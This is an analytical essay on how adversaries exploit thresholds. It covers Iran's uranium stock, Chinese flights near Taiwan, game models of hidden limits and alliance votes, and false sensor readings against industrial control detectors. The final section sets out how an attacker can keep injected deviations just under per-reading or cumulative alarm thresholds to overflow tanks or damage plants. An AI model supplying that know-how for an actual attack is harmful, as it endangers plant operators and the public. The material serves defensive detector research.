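The best evidence would be a record of Iranian officials setting conversion targets by reference to the Israeli limit. Public statements are much weaker evidence. In response to the IAEA's November 2013 report, Iran's government told the agency that the programme was peaceful and that it had never diverted nuclear material. It had reason to say this whatever its motives, and governments dislike admitting that they yielded to a threat. A breakdown at the conversion plant when the stock was at 240 kg would have been more informative, but Iran's stock never got that close to the limit. After such a breakdown, a government trying to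 respect the limit would have cut production, while one that only wanted fuel would have let the stock grow until the plant was working again.

Iran's uranium stock stayed below the limit while the country expanded its capacity, but the figures do not show that the limit caused either.

### Limiting the time instead of the stock

A defender could base its threshold on how long an adversary would need to cross the line. Suppose the defender needs two months to detect a rush and respond. It must then act when the stockpile is 30 kg below the line if the adversary can add 15 kg a month, or 60 kg below if the adversary can add 30 kg a month. Each new centrifuge therefore lowers the stockpile at which the defender must act, even if the adversary has not switched it on.

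The time an adversary needs to make the material for a bomb cannot be measured directly. It depends on how well the centrifuges work, how the adversary connects them and how many it could start at once. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated in November 2012 that Iran would need 28 to 103 days. A defender that needed 60 days' warning would have had to act at once on the low estimate but could have waited on the high one. An adversary can also dispute an estimate far more easily than the measured weight of a stockpile.

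Negotiators can avoid some of this trouble by limiting several quantities that inspectors can count, at levels that keep breakout time long. Iran and six major powers did this in an interim agreement in November 2013, which took effect the following January. The IAEA (2014) reported that by February 2014 Iran had stopped enriching above 5% at Fordow and at the main Natanz plant, and its near-20% stock had fallen to 160.6 kg. Iran was diluting part of what remained and converting the rest to oxide. It had also stopped adding centrifuges, which the agreement did not allow even if Iran converted more gas. It had stopped installing major components at the Arak reactor and had given inspectors access to the workshops where it built centrifuges.

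The final agreement, in 2015, went further. It capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to no more than 3.67%, limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges at Natanz, banned enrichment at Fordow and required Iran to remove the core of the Arak reactor. American officials said these limits would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before. Most of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, and they could not directly constrain a plant that inspectors did not know about.

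The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By February 2021, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), Iran again had near-20% enriched uranium from Fordow, and its supreme leader was threatening to enrich to 60%. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In the following months, IAEA inspectors could not verify what had happened to that uranium.

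## Chinese flights around Taiwan: small steps against a published limit and an undisclosed one

Iran could tell how close it was to Netanyahu's limit by weighing its uranium, but China can measure its distance from only one of the two limits it faces around Taiwan. Taiwan has said it would consider it a first strike if a Chinese military aircraft entered its territorial airspace, which begins 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its coast. The United States, whose help Taiwan would probably need in a war, refuses to say whether it would fight. Chinese military aircraft fly near the island thousands of times a year, mostly in areas where Taiwan only watches them.

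### From the identification zone to the 12-mile line

Taiwan tracks approaching aircraft for early warning in its air defence identification zone, an area of international airspace. In practice the zone begins at the median line, which runs down the middle of the strait between Taiwan and China. The contiguous zone begins 24 nautical miles from Taiwan, and the territorial sea and airspace begin at 12.

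| Period | Chinese military flights detected near Taiwan | Flights that entered the identification zone |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 380 |
| 2021 | – | 972 |
| 2022 | – | 1,738 |
| 2023 | 4,734 | 1,703 |
| 2024 | 5,107 | about 3,075 |
| 2025 | 5,709 | 3,764 |
| January–October 2026 | 2,264 | at most 216 a month |

The sources differ on the number of entries into the zone in 2024. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, report that entries rose by 22.4% in 2025, which implies about 3,075 the year before. ASPI's *China's military coercion of Taiwan* gives 3,615 for 2024, which would make the rise only 4%.

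The Hans India's *Chinese military aircraft incursions near Taiwan increased 15-fold in last five years* reproduces a steeper series published by Taiwan's ruling party, which rises from 380 flights in 2020 to 5,709 in 2025. The count jumps from 1,738 in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023, apparently because the party switched from counting entries into the zone to counting every flight detected. Entries alone rose about tenfold from 2020 to 2025.

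Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counted 2,264 flights in the first ten months of 2026, about half the 4,569 in the same months of 2025. The busiest month for entries into the zone was May, with 216, according to Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, May 2026 Update*. The monthly average in 2025 was 314. But China can still send many aircraft at once. On 3 November Taiwan reported 49 aircraft, the most in one day that year, and 31 of them crossed the median line, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026).

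Crossings of the median line used to be rare. According to CSIS's *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, the United States drew the line in 1954, and it served as an unofficial boundary although Beijing never accepted it. In October 2020 Taiwan's defence minister reported 49 crossings so far that year and called it a record. This conflicts with CSIS's count of fewer than 24 known crossings in all the years before August 2022, but both figures are small. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and 302 Chinese aircraft crossed the line that month. The total for 2022 was 564. In October 2026, a quiet month, 137 of 232 flights crossed the line.

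China also sends balloons. In January 2024 Taiwan's defence ministry reported several that passed over the island itself, and Taiwan did not shoot them down. Two more appeared in November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta 24 aeronaves militares chinas cerca de la isla* (2026), and Taiwan again only tracked them. Because balloons drift with the wind, China can always call a crossing an accident.

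China came closest to the 12-mile line with ships and rockets during the Justice Mission 2025 exercise, in the last days of that year. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, found that five of the eight exercise zones extended across the line into Taiwan's territorial waters, and the edge of one lay less than five nautical miles from the coast. No Chinese ship crossed the line, however. Taiwanese media reported that ten of the 27 rockets landed inside the 24-mile line, closer than in any earlier live-fire exercise.

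Activity at sea grew in 2026 as the flights declined. Taiwan's coast guard recorded 66 incursions by Chinese government vessels from January to October, mostly around the outlying islands of Kinmen and Dongsha. Four occurred on 18 October, each in a different area. The vessels are mainly coast guard and survey ships, so a defender that fired on one would be attacking a civilian agency.

### What the three governments say

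Taiwan's forces used to understand a first strike as artillery or missile fire. In October 2022 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that this had changed because China now used other means, such as drones. He said that an aircraft entering Taiwan's airspace would count as a first strike. Taiwan has therefore published this limit without specifying how it would respond if an aircraft crossed it.

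Outside that limit, Taiwan has no law enforcement authority and can only monitor Chinese aircraft, even after they cross the median line, according to TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*. Taiwan usually sends up patrol aircraft, deploys ships and activates coastal missile systems.

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist the use of force against the island, but it does not require the United States to use that capacity. Officials and scholars call this policy strategic ambiguity. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and his officials then said that the policy had not changed. When CBS asked President Trump in an interview broadcast in November 2025 whether American forces would defend Taiwan if China attacked,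 he replied that people would find out if it happened.

Trump said he "wasn't worried" about the December exercise. The State Department called on China to stop its military pressure, and on 1 January 2026 the department's spokesman restated American opposition to unilateral changes to the status quo. Neither Trump nor the department said how the United States would respond to such a change.

China's government denies that it is encroaching. It regards Taiwan as an inalienable part of its territory and has not ruled out force. In October 2026 its defence ministry called the training around the island "natural and justified", and it presented Justice Mission as a necessary answer to an American arms package worth $11.1 billion. On this account, Washington and Taipei are the ones taking small steps, with each arms sale and official visit. Some Western writers recommend such steps. A commentary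 published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues for using salami tactics against China in return. It praises a visit to Taiwan by the heads of three Baltic parliamentary committees for weakening a Chinese taboo.

China has a vague threshold of its own. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorizes "non-peaceful means" if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted, but gives no criteria for deciding when they are.

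### When a rival accepts a fait accompli

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass models two decisions. A state first decides whether to launch a fait accompli, which costs it c and gains it influence worth i. Its rival then decides whether to accept the change or retaliate. If the rival accepts, it loses i now and expects to lose a further f to later encroachments. Retaliating costs it r and reverses the change with probability v, in which case it avoids both losses. Its average loss from retaliating is therefore r + (1 − v)(i + f), and it accepts the change when this is more than i + f, which simplifies to

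r > v(i + f).

The state also has to find the move worthwhile. If it expects later gains worth g, an accepted fait accompli pays when i + g is greater than c. The two conditions together set a lower and an upper limit on the size of the step:

c − g < i < r/v − f.

Suppose the rival would lose 10 by retaliating, retaliation works half the time, and the rival fears later losses of 12. Suppose also that the state loses 1 by taking the step and expects nothing further from it. Any step worth between 1 and 8 then benefits the state and draws no response. If the rival fears later losses of 16, the largest safe step falls to 4. If it fears losses of 12 but retaliation works 80% of the time, the largest safe step is 0.5, less than the 1 the state loses by taking it, so the tactic fails.

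Maass derives five conditions that favour salami tactics, each of which widens this range: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, retaliation is unlikely to reverse the change, the state loses little by carrying out the fait accompli, the rival has little fear of further predation, and the state expects further gains.

A state may also go ahead even when it knows its rival will retaliate. If the retaliation inflicts a punishment u, the step is still worth taking when (1 − v)(i + g) is greater than c + u. This is most likely when the prize is large and the rival cannot take it back.

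### How well the flights fit

Retaliation would be very dangerous for Taiwan. If it shot down an aircraft over international waters, it would be firing first on a nuclear-armed neighbour. According to the CEPA commentary, Russian intrusions into NATO airspace pose a related problem, because officials can dismiss each one as an accident and a military response to any one risks looking disproportionate.

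The flights are also cheap for China, whose pilots need the training anyway, but expensive for Taiwan. According to Jo's *Taiwan Military Authorities Report China Crossing Median Line 49 Times This Year*, Taiwan had sent up fighters 2,972 times by early October 2020, at a cost of about 25.5 billion Taiwan dollars, or 8.6 million each time. China's government also openly wants further gains, up to the whole island.

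Reversal is harder to apply to flights. Nobody can undo a flight, so v is zero for each one, and Maass's formula implies that Taiwan should never accept any loss to retaliate. This follows from his model's assumption that a response protects the future only if it also reverses the present step. A real response might discourage the next step without reversing the present one. It makes more sense to ask whether a response could restore the old custom of Chinese aircraft staying behind the median line, which Taiwan lost in 2022. CSIS considers that loss permanent.

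The model's condition about fear fits this case worst. In the model, frightening the rival narrows the range of safe steps. China does try to reassure Taiwan by calling the flights routine, but official posters for Justice Mission showed Chinese forces cutting Taiwan's supply lines and missiles and arrows striking the island. Perhaps Chinese leaders think retaliation would hurt Taiwan so much that its fear makes no difference. Or perhaps they use the exercises to coerce Taiwan's voters and deter the United States, which is a different strategy from taking slices unnoticed.

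The number of Chinese flights halved in 2026, but the aircraft still cross the median line every few days and Taiwan still only monitors them, so China has kept the precedent with fewer flights. The reason for the decline is uncertain. When flights dipped slightly in late 2025, Lin and colleagues suggested a temporary adjustment for diplomatic reasons, a shift towards operations farther from China, or disruption from purges of senior officers. There is some support for the diplomatic explanation. Taiwan detected 82 flights in four days in mid-September 2026 but only 15 in the five days during and just after President Xi's visit to Washington. Connell notes that the timing is the only evidence of intent.

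### Florida, Georgia and Ukraine

Maass tested his model on two historical cases. In the 1810s Spain held Florida with a few weak forts while rebellions broke out across its American empire. President Madison sent agents to encourage local uprisings, used the uprisings as a reason to annex the district around Baton Rouge in 1810, and took Mobile in 1813. General Andrew Jackson seized most of the remaining forts in 1818, supposedly exceeding his orders. Spain ceded Florida in 1819 because it could not risk a war in which it might lose the rest of its empire.

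Russia separated Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014. In Crimea it used soldiers without insignia, whom President Putin at first described as local self-defence groups. American leaders ruled out a military response both times. Maass thinks Putin probably expected economic sanctions over Crimea and went ahead because he valued the peninsula more than avoiding them. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at over $100 billion, probably more than Putin had expected.

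Maass chose both cases because they suited the model, and in both the expanding state got what it wanted. The cases show that the conditions can occur together with the tactic. Showing that the conditions make the tactic more likely would also require cases in which states could have used it but did not, which Maass leaves to later studies.

His advice to defenders follows from the same inequality. They can prepare responses less harmful to themselves, such as sanctions or a fait accompli of their own elsewhere, which lowers r. They can also fortify likely targets so that the aggressor has to fight at the outset, though this does little against aircraft that never land.

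### What an adversary does about a hidden threshold

The United States relies on concealment instead, and a small calculation shows what this can achieve. Suppose the adversary believes that the defender's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A step of size s gains it s if the step stays below the threshold. If the step crosses the threshold, the defender responds, and the adversary gains nothing and loses 4. The chance of crossing is s/10, so the average gain is

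s(1 − s/10) − 4(s/10) = 0.6s − s²/10.

This is greatest at s = 3, where it equals 0.9. If the adversary knew the threshold was 5, it would go up to the limit and gain 5. Concealment therefore shrinks the step from 5 to 3 but raises the probability of a clash from 0 to 0.3.

Whether the defender benefits from hiding its threshold depends on how much it would lose in a clash. With a hidden threshold, it gives up 3 with a probability of 0.7, an average of 2.1, which is 2.9 less than the 5 it gives up when the threshold is known. The probability of a clash is 0.3, so if the defender loses K in a clash, concealment is better as long as 0.3K is less than 2.9. K must therefore be below about 9.7, roughly twice the loss under a known threshold. A defender might accept that risk if the clash would be a skirmish between patrol boats, but the losses in a war over Taiwan would be far above that limit.

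The best argument for concealing the threshold is that the size of the penalty then affects what the adversary does. When the threshold is known, the adversary stays below it and avoids the penalty, so a larger penalty changes nothing. When the threshold is hidden, the adversary's best step is 5 minus half the penalty. Raising the penalty from 4 to 8 reduces the step from 3 to 1 and the chance of a clash to 0.1, and a penalty of 10 or more stops the adversary from moving. War with the United States would be a very large penalty for China.

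But this works only if the adversary thinks that even a tiny step might cross the threshold. If it is sure that the threshold is at least 4, it can take 4 without risk, however severe the penalty for going further. China is in this position with its flights, because nobody expects the United States to go to war over an aircraft that crosses the median line. Ambiguity may deter a blockade or an invasion without deterring the smaller steps that everyone knows will be tolerated.

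Concealment also helps defenders with high thresholds more than those with low ones. A defender whose real threshold is 9 loses 3 instead of 9 by hiding it, while one whose threshold is 2 ends up in a clash that it could have avoided by publishing the number. Defenders that would respond early therefore have a reason to disclose their thresholds, and an adversary may take silence as a sign of tolerance. Announcing a low number doesn't prove that a defender would respond early, since a tolerant defender could announce the same one.

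### How safe steps reveal a fixed threshold

Keeping the threshold secret protects the defender less when the adversary can try again. If a step of 3 passes and the threshold stays the same, the adversary can repeat that step at no risk. After ten rounds it has taken 30.

The adversary can also test a larger step. If a step of 3 did not cross the threshold, the threshold must lie between 3 and 10, so a step of 4 has a 1 in 7 chance of crossing it. Success brings the adversary 1 more than the safe step would. Failure leaves it 7 worse off, because it gives up the 3 it could have had and loses another 4. For a single round, the test is not quite worthwhile, since the average gain is 6/7 and the average loss is 1. If the adversary can use the new level once more, the average gain doubles to 12/7 and the test becomes worthwhile. An adversary that expects a long contest will therefore go past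 3.

An adversary that escalates from 3 to 5 has a 2 in 7 chance of provoking a response, which is the chance that the threshold lies between those values, whether it takes one large step or twenty small ones. With small steps, though, it crosses the threshold by only a little, so it learns almost exactly where the threshold is and may find it easier to apologize.

China has learned from thousands of flights that neither Taiwan nor the United States will fight over the median line. It can infer much less from them about the response to a blockade, which would be a far greater escalation than anything it has tried. The lessons may also go out of date, because a new American president can hold a different view from the last one. A probe that was safe in 2022 is weaker evidence about the threshold in 2026.

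### Ambiguity or clarity

Supporters of strategic ambiguity argue that it restrains both sides. China has to reckon with possible American intervention, and Taiwan can't count on it. If Taiwan were certain of American help, it might declare independence, which would cross China's threshold.

They also point out that an adversary can see from a published limit what lies outside it. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians disagree about whether the speech influenced the decision to invade.

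The argument for publishing a threshold is that hiding it can lead to a fight neither side wants. In the calculation above, this happens three times in ten because the adversary guesses wrong. Publishing the threshold would prevent these fights if the adversary believed the announcement.

That condition is hard to meet when the threshold is low. In *The Threshold Requirement in Asymmetric Conflicts*, Cohen and Bitton (2015) ask why strong states put up with repeated small attacks sponsored by weaker ones, even when one war that ended the attacks could do less harm than the whole series. They argue that once a small attack has occurred, both governments would rather negotiate than fight. The weaker state foresees this, so the threat of war deters it only when negotiations are likely to fail, for example because a leader wants a war for domestic reasons.

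The model does not cover two great powers, but the difficulty would probably be worse between nuclear-armed states. If the United States promised to go to war over a single aircraft inside the 12-mile line, China could expect American officials to call before carrying out the threat.

Clear statements can also provoke retaliation. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation", which China took to mean that Japanese forces could legally join the fighting. According to Lin and colleagues, China responded with economic penalties and military exercises, and in December its fighters locked their radar onto Japanese jets. Takaichi had said only that such a situation could arise, so even a partial move towards clarity drew retaliation. It is too early to tell whether her statement also made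 China more cautious about Taiwan.

There is no clean historical comparison between the published limit and the undisclosed one. China has not invaded Taiwan during more than four decades of American ambiguity about defending the island, but for much of that time it lacked the forces to do so.

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice for automated decisions, such as whether a bank should reveal how it scores loan applicants. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues showed that keeping a decision rule secret can lead its owner to make more errors, an increase they call the "price of opacity".

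Suppose, for example, that a bank wants to lend to applicants whose true score is at least 5, and applicants can raise their apparent score by up to 2 points. If the passing score is public, the bank can set it at 7, and only applicants with a true score of 5 or more will be able to reach it. If the bank hides the passing score and applicants guess that it is 6, those with true scores between 5 and 7 will fail. Someone at 5.5 will raise their score only to 6, and someone at 6.5 won't raise it at all. The bank then rejects applicants it wanted, who would have passed if they had known the passing score.

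A Chinese pilot who doesn't want to start a war can stay outside Taiwan's 12-mile limit because Taiwan has published it. Similarly, an innocent agent would keep clear of a defender's threshold if it knew where it was.

A defender can also disclose only part of its rule. Lee Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* that giving applicants truthful but incomplete information about a selection rule can help the rule's owner, because it can let qualified applicants pass while unqualified ones still fail. Taiwan does something similar when it discloses where its limit lies but not how it will respond if aircraft cross it.

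### When several allies have to agree

Any American threshold belongs to one government. An alliance has to combine the judgments of several, and its voting rule then becomes part of the threshold. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, treats the vote as a test that sorts real attacks from false alarms. Each member votes to retaliate with probability p if the attack is real and with probability q if it is not, and the alliance acts when enough members vote for it. If two votes out of four are enough, the chance of responding to a real attack is

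1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³,

and substituting q for p gives the chance of responding wrongly. The table applies his method to four members who each recognize and answer a real attack 75% of the time and vote to retaliate over a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Votes needed out of four | Chance of responding to a real attack | Chance of responding to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
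| 2 | 94.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% |

Requiring two votes is better on both counts than leaving the decision to one member, who would respond to 75% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. Aambø compared several voting schemes across 14 combinations of probabilities and found that equal votes with a threshold of two did best on average. He calls this majority rule, although two out of four is only half. Under this rule, the alliance responded to 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one combination in which members were nearly guessing.

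An adversary that knows the rule attacks when its expected gain is positive. If the chance of retaliation is 92%, the gain from an unanswered attack must be about 11.5 times the loss from retaliation for an attack to be worthwhile. If the four members in the table had to agree unanimously, as NATO members do, a gain of only half that loss would be enough.

These figures assume an unmistakable attack, but salami tactics work by making each member less sure that an attack has occurred or less willing to retaliate. If a small encroachment lowers each member's chance of voting to retaliate from 75% to 40%, the alliance that requires two votes responds only 52% of the time, and the one that requires unanimity responds less than 3% of the time. Under unanimity, one doubtful member can block a response, so the adversary doesn't have to persuade the whole alliance that the step is harmless.

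Aambø also assumes that members make their mistakes independently, which he admits is highly unlikely among allies who share intelligence. If all four rely on the same radar picture and it gives a false alarm 10% of the time, they will all vote to retaliate each time it does. The chance of a false response is then 10% under every rule in the table, including unanimity, and a third party has to deceive only one source.

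## False sensor readings kept below an alarm threshold

Someone who controls a sensor in a plant can feed false readings to its computers, just as someone who controls a shared radar picture can mislead a whole alliance. The computers that run the plant's pumps and valves rely entirely on sensor readings to track its state, so if a reading is lower than the real pressure, they may let the pressure rise. Stuxnet, a computer worm found on systems in Iran in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges by changing their speed. It could also alter the data going to and from the controllers without the operators noticing.

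In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues argued that such attackers can hide their software but not its effect on the physical process. A defender can therefore check whether the plant behaves as physics predicts.

### Comparing each reading with a prediction

For a water tank, the predicted next level is the current level plus the net inflow (water in minus water out) divided by the area of the base. For more complicated processes, engineers usually estimate a model from past records. The detector compares each reading with the prediction, and the size of the difference is the deviation. Even without an attack, the deviation is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and models are inexact, so the threshold has to leave some room for it.

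The simplest detector checks each reading separately and raises an alarm when the reading deviates from the prediction by more than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 mm and the detector predicts each level from the previous reading. An adversary who knows this can make every reading 0.9 mm lower than the prediction. After 100 readings, the reported level is 90 mm below the real one, and the detector has raised no alarm. It keeps no record of earlier deviations, much as Tit for Two Tats restarts its count after every cooperative move.

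### Adding up the deviations

A cumulative detector keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero. After each reading it replaces S with

max(0, S + deviation − allowance)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance is the amount of deviation the detector forgives each time. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, constant deviations of 0.9 add 0.4 to S at each reading:

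| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The fifth reading brings S exactly to the threshold, and the sixth raises the alarm. A per-reading detector with a threshold of 1 would have accepted these deviations indefinitely.

S can't fall below zero, so an adversary can't build up credit with small deviations. Without that rule, 100 readings with a deviation of only 0.1 would bring S down to −40, and the adversary could then send 105 readings with a deviation of 0.9 without triggering an alarm. Danny Champion's program in Axelrod's second tournament had this weakness, because its response depended on the opponent's cooperation rate over the whole game.

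But a constant deviation of 0.5 never raises an alarm, because the detector subtracts exactly as much as it adds. The detector's memory limits how fast the damage grows, but the gap between the tank's reported and real levels would still widen by 50 mm every 100 readings.

Cárdenas and colleagues derived the largest constant deviation that can stay undetected for n readings:

threshold/n + allowance.

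The table applies this to the example, and compares the total with what a per-reading threshold of 1 would let through.

| Readings | Largest constant deviation, cumulative detector | Total deviation, cumulative detector | Total deviation, per-reading detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 52 | 100 |

The cumulative detector is worse against a sudden jump but better against anything that lasts more than four readings. A defender can run both, though each adds some false alarms.

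Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also helps the adversary much more against the per-reading detector than against the cumulative one. Doubling the per-reading threshold doubles the damage the adversary can do over 100 readings, from 100 to 200. Doubling the cumulative threshold from 2 to 4 raises the total only from 52 to 54, because the adversary can use the extra room only once.

### False alarms against undetected damage

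Researchers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. This measure is useless against an adversary who knows the threshold and always stays below it, because the detector catches none of those attacks. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the greatest damage an undetected adversary can do per unit of time and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. They preferred this time to a false alarm rate because a low rate can still mean frequent false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes a decision every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

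Researchers tested a per-reading detector and a cumulative detector in a room-size water treatment plant. The controller closed a tank's inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so an attacker had to make the reported level 0.3 m lower than the real one. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average, and counted false alarms during eight hours of normal operation. With the per-reading detector, the attacker could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was set so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative detector could prevent an overflow with a threshold that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes.

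Urbina and colleagues considered that rate tolerable, but it means eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. The estimate is also rough, since at that rate a detector would raise only about three alarms in eight hours.

The cumulative detector delayed an attacker for less time in another part of the plant, where water with a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. An undetected adversary could push the pH below that level in less than three minutes when the detector used either of two simpler models, and in a little over five minutes when it used the most accurate one. No model could prevent this indefinitely.

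The researchers also used network records from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. Here too, raising the cumulative threshold made little difference to the damage once the adversary had used up the extra room. Predictions based on two closely related signals left the adversary less room than predictions based on one, if he controlled only one of the two. In a simulation of power grid frequency, the per-reading detector did better only at thresholds so low that false alarms came every 2.4 seconds on average.

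Cárdenas and colleagues had earlier obtained a more reassuring result from a simulated chemical reactor, which normally ran at a pressure of 2,700 kPa and became unsafe above 3,000 kPa. They simulated 10,000 40-hour runs without attacks and set each sensor's allowance just above its average deviation in those runs. They then chose high thresholds, which produced no false alarms in another 1,000 runs. For the pressure sensor, the allowance was 4.1 kPa and the threshold 10,000, so the deviation could average 5.1 kPa over 10,000 readings without an alarm. The researchers launched several kinds of 20-hour attack that went undetected, and the reactor stayed safe.

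The reactor's slow response limited the attack. False readings needed at least ten hours to make the reactor unsafe, so the detector could wait a couple of hours before raising an alarm. A large early deviation achieved little because S reached the threshold before the reactor had responded much, and the adversary could then add only small deviations. It also helped that the reactor followed its model closely, but the researchers warn that many large control systems are less resilient.

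### How much better is a detector with memory?

A fair comparison of the per-reading and cumulative detectors has to give both the same false alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths (2017) did this in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* for a simulated reactor with three sensors. They combined the sensors' squared deviations into one number, scaled to average 3 in normal operation. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the per-reading threshold was 9.83, and they chose an allowance of 6 and a threshold of 4.1 for the cumulative detector.

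In a long undetected attack, the limit on how far the adversary can distort the controller's estimate of the plant's state is proportional to the square root of the per-reading threshold for one detector, and of the allowance for the other. The ratio is therefore

√(9.83/6) = 1.28,

so the per-reading detector allows 28% more distortion. This is a modest advantage for memory, partly because the allowance was twice the honest average. With an allowance just above 3, the ratio would approach 1.81. The cumulative threshold would have to rise to about 12 to keep the same false alarm rate, but the extra distortion this permits at the start of an attack fades over time.

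For a system with two sensors and false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, Murguia and Ruths claim that the per-reading detector allows at least twice as much distortion as the other detector, but their formula gives a range of about 1.5 to 2.1 times. The limits on distortion apply only to processes that settle without intervention. If a process is unstable, an undetected adversary may be able to make the error grow indefinitely under either detector.

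Later research has shown how much a defender can lose by trying to eliminate false alarms. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) analyzes a detector that checks each reading against a threshold just high enough that ordinary disturbances never trigger it. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues proved that, with this threshold, the guaranteed limit on the controller's error is at least as large under an undetected attack as in normal operation. They expect it to be larger in nearly all practical cases, because the ordinary disturbance that causes the largest deviation is rarely the one that causes the largest error. An adversary can choose a deviation that is as large as the threshold permits and in the most harmful direction.

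This matters because some automatic safety systems rely on the normal limit. The adversary's contribution to the error falls in direct proportion to the threshold, so the defender can gain safety by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. The defender can also make the controller rely less on its sensors, though this makes it somewhat less accurate in normal operation.

### When honest errors add up

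Memory also makes a detector more sensitive to accidental faults. Suppose a sensor ages until its average deviation is 0.55. A per-reading detector with a threshold of 1 would not raise an alarm, but in the earlier example S grows by 0.05 at each reading and sets off an alarm at the 41st. If the defender raises the allowance to 0.6 to avoid such alarms, the adversary can also keep a constant deviation of 0.6 without being detected.

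Repeated small faults have a similar effect. If a sticking valve causes five deviations of 0.9, S reaches 2 without an alarm. Five ordinary readings with a deviation of 0.3 bring it down to 1. If the valve then sticks again, the alarm sounds at the third reading, although the second fault is no worse than the first.

Murguia and Ruths showed that if the allowance is below the average honest deviation, false alarms are inevitable however high the threshold is. In their simulation, S grew steadily when the allowance was 85% or 95% of that average but stayed bounded at 105%. A defender who wants to leave an adversary as little room as possible therefore has little margin if the plant changes. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds a cumulative stage to a per-reading detector because single readings can miss gradual attacks, but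 it sets the allowance exactly at the normal average, which leaves no margin.

Other recent experiments have weakened the case for using a cumulative detector alone. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), a cumulative detector was sometimes more sensitive to small errors in an attacker's model of the plant than a detector that learns the normal pattern of recent readings. But noisy readings made the cumulative detector's results irregular, so it could catch one attack and miss a very similar one. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that a detector using a moving window of readings was more accurate than a cumulative one designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible.

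A window is one of several ways to shorten a detector's memory. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, also lists weighted averages that gradually discount old readings. A shorter memory makes the effect of accidental faults fade sooner, but an adversary can also wait for the effect of its own deviations to fade.

Detectors can also miss changes that resemble ordinary operation. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on an industrial motor, detectors caught abrupt changes but missed steps small enough to resemble the motor's normal fluctuations as it settled at a new speed.

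How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Cárdenas and colleagues tested an automatic response in which the controller replaces a suspect sensor's readings with the model's predictions. They cut their thresholds to a tenth and ran the reactor 1,000 times without attacks, which produced 61, 106 and 53 false alarms on the three sensors. The pressure never rose above 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa when there were no alarms. Because these false alarms did so little harm, the defender could use a lower threshold, as the formula for balancing the two kinds of error implies.

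It also means a third party would gain little by provoking a false alarm. If the plant shut down at every alarm, six deviations of 0.9 would stop production in the earlier example, though a detector that checks each reading separately would ignore them. The researchers intended the automatic response only as a stopgap until a person could investigate.

### What the adversary cannot see

Even when the defender publishes a cumulative detector's allowance and threshold, an adversary may not know how much more deviation the detector will tolerate. That depends on the current value of its running total, S, which the detector does not send over the network. An adversary would need the complete history of readings to calculate it. Murguia and Ruths count this as an advantage over per-reading detectors, but it hinders only an adversary who tries to use the gap between S and the threshold. An adversary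 whose deviations equal the allowance leaves S unchanged and doesn't need to know its value.

False readings kept below the threshold may also be detectable by whether they fall above or below the predicted value. Normal errors usually fall on both sides, and if each side is equally likely, 12 in a row will fall on the same side only once in 2,048 times. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a detector that checks the signs of the deviations for such patterns and can find some attacks that a cumulative detector misses. It works only if the false readings look less random than normal ones.

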